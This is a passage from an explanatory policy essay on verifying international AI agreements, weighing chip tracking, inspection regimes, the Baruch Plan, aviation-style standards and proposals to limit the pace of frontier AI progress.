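They conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of a treaty most likely to fail as the compute limit falls. Tracking new chips from the factory and watching known data centers should remain more reliable. Governments have a reason to start tracking chips before they agree on any limit, because each year of delay adds to the number of untracked chips that inspectors would later have to find.

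### Three inspections or seven

Daley imagines a treaty of this kind between the United States and China. Each side would declare large training runs in advance, and undeclared ones would be forbidden. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run office would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The treaty would only give warning, without capping anyone's AI. Daley thinks both sides might want that warning if neither expects a small lead to become permanent, but a leader who did expect that would have no reason to sign.

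Even rivals who want an agreement may disagree about how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Suppose they recorded 100 ambiguous events in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. The inspectors would have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one test with three inspections and a 53 percent chance with seven.

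No calculation could settle what chance of detection was good enough. American opponents of a ban also stressed that a cheater might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but experts disagreed about how practical it was. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

More inspections would also have meant more opportunities for spying. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because access that proves a state is complying can also expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

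To illustrate the argument with numbers, suppose inspectors can see a share m of a state's activity. The state gains B from the agreement and loses S × m from exposed secrets, so it accepts inspections only up to m = B/S. Its rival needs to see at least a share m*. If B is 6, S is 10 and m* is 50 percent, they can agree, because the state will accept up to 60 percent.

Better AI could ruin this agreement. Suppose it reduces the access inspectors need to find violations, m*, to 40 percent, but also helps them extract twice as many secrets from what they see. The state will then tolerate only 30 percent, which is less than the inspectors need. This is Daley's main objection to relying on better monitoring technology. A government also has to worry about what future AI could learn from data inspectors have already stored.

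As a partial remedy, Daley proposes a monitoring system that reveals only whether a run complied and lets the inspected state check exactly what information leaves the site. The fingerprinting proposals have a similar aim, but it is still unproven that any system can do this against a hostile government. Daley also wants the two sides to test methods together before they negotiate. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban, a pace far too slow for AI.

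Baker and Daley disagree less than they seem to. Baker's conclusion depends on engineers finding ways to protect secrets, and Daley doubts that they can protect them fully. That doubt is most serious for detailed records of how a company trains its models, and matters much less for the number of chips in a building, which a spy could estimate anyway. An article in AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, similarly finds that reporting requirements transfer to AI more easily than deep access to systems and training data.

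Someone must also be willing to demand an inspection. An earlier article in AMC Insights (2026) notes that states have not used formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful patron. It proposes a new AI inspectorate, separate from the IAEA, with automatic inspections when electricity use or chip sales look unusual. Small countries would then not have to accuse a large one, but a superpower could still refuse to admit inspectors.

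### International ownership

The Baruch Plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, would have gone much further than inspection. It proposed putting uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material under an international authority. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee had favored international ownership because only the authority would be allowed to run such plants. Any that a government ran itself would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what it was for.

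The Baruch Plan failed for several reasons. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted all bombs destroyed first. Baruch also insisted that no country could veto the punishment of violators, and Moscow expected to lose most votes at the United Nations. Moscow also did not want foreign inspectors in its closed country. In July 1946, while the talks continued, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific. Since Stalin already had his own program, a more generous offer might have failed too. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that governments eventually agreed on test bans and nonproliferation, which left the weapons in national hands.

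The plan depended on a short period when one government had all the bombs and very few plants could make more. No government has a similar monopoly on AI, and private companies own the leading models. International ownership would not make violations obvious either, because even if only an international laboratory were allowed to train the most powerful models, other data centers would still need the same chips to serve customers.

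Joint control would be easier to phase in for AI chips than for nuclear weapons. Two countries could transfer their chips a tenth at a time, each confirming the other's last transfer before making its next, so a cheater would gain at most one step. This is harder with bombs because the last few matter most. But a country could hand over all its declared chips and still keep a secret copy of its best model to run on hidden ones. Joint control might therefore suit a few especially dangerous kinds of research, if both countries already feared them, but it would not work for frontier AI as a whole.

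### Standards and rules of conduct

Horowitz and Kahn would rather copy bodies that manage widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards and audits whether governments enforce them on their own airlines. Other countries can then refuse flights from a country with weak oversight.

Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose an international body that would certify countries whose AI regulation met a minimum standard. Members could refuse to buy AI products from uncertified countries or to sell them chips. Access to markets would be the incentive to comply, as access to reactors was in the NPT. The threat of losing that access would influence a company that wants to sell abroad, but not a military laboratory that sells nothing.

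Aviation standards also improved because investigators learned from crashes. That is a good model for faulty medical software or biased hiring systems, but a poor one for dangers so large that the first accident could be a catastrophe. Horowitz and Kahn worry that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time from more practical solutions, but such an agency and those solutions would mostly address different problems.

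Klyman and Piliero would limit what states do with AI, since nobody can contain the technology. One precedent they use is the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on warships, which required advance notice of dangerous maneuvers. Governments could similarly give notice of large training runs, which would amount to Daley's treaty without the inspections. Another precedent is the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space.

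The most relevant precedent for rules of conduct on AGI is the 2015 pledge by Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that their countries would not hack companies to steal commercial secrets. Such theft seemed to decline at first, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. Rules of conduct are easy to adopt and don't require anyone to find hidden chips, but they depend on violations being traced and on the victim being able to respond.

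### Pacing the frontier

The most prominent current proposal that needs verification comes from Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI has begun to improve much faster because it helps build its successors, and that developers should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. The plan has three parts:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
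2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that would require them, along with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank.

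Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave. The legislation that Amodei now supports could fix this inside the United States if it included penalties.

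Evaluators embedded in American AI companies would not reassure China, even though their job is like the IAEA's, checking from inside a country that companies follow the rules. China has little reason to trust an American evaluator's word about an American company, and the United States would feel the same about a Chinese evaluator reporting on a Chinese company. Each government would want evidence it could check for itself. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that current methods can probably prove which version of a model is running without revealing its weights, which would supply a little of this evidence.

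A limit on the speed of AI progress is particularly hard to verify between rivals. Suppose two countries agree that AI capability may double only every eight months instead of every four. After one month, a complying country's AI will have improved by 9 percent and a cheating country's by 19 percent, a difference that today's tests could easily miss. After a year, the complying country's AI will have improved 2.8-fold and the cheater's 8-fold. The violation would be obvious by then, but the cheater would already have the better AI.

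A limit on the compute that companies may use for automated AI research would be easier to enforce, at least in known data centers. Inspectors could compare the work a company declared for a month with the work its chips had done, and ask about any discrepancy before undeclared research produced a large lead.
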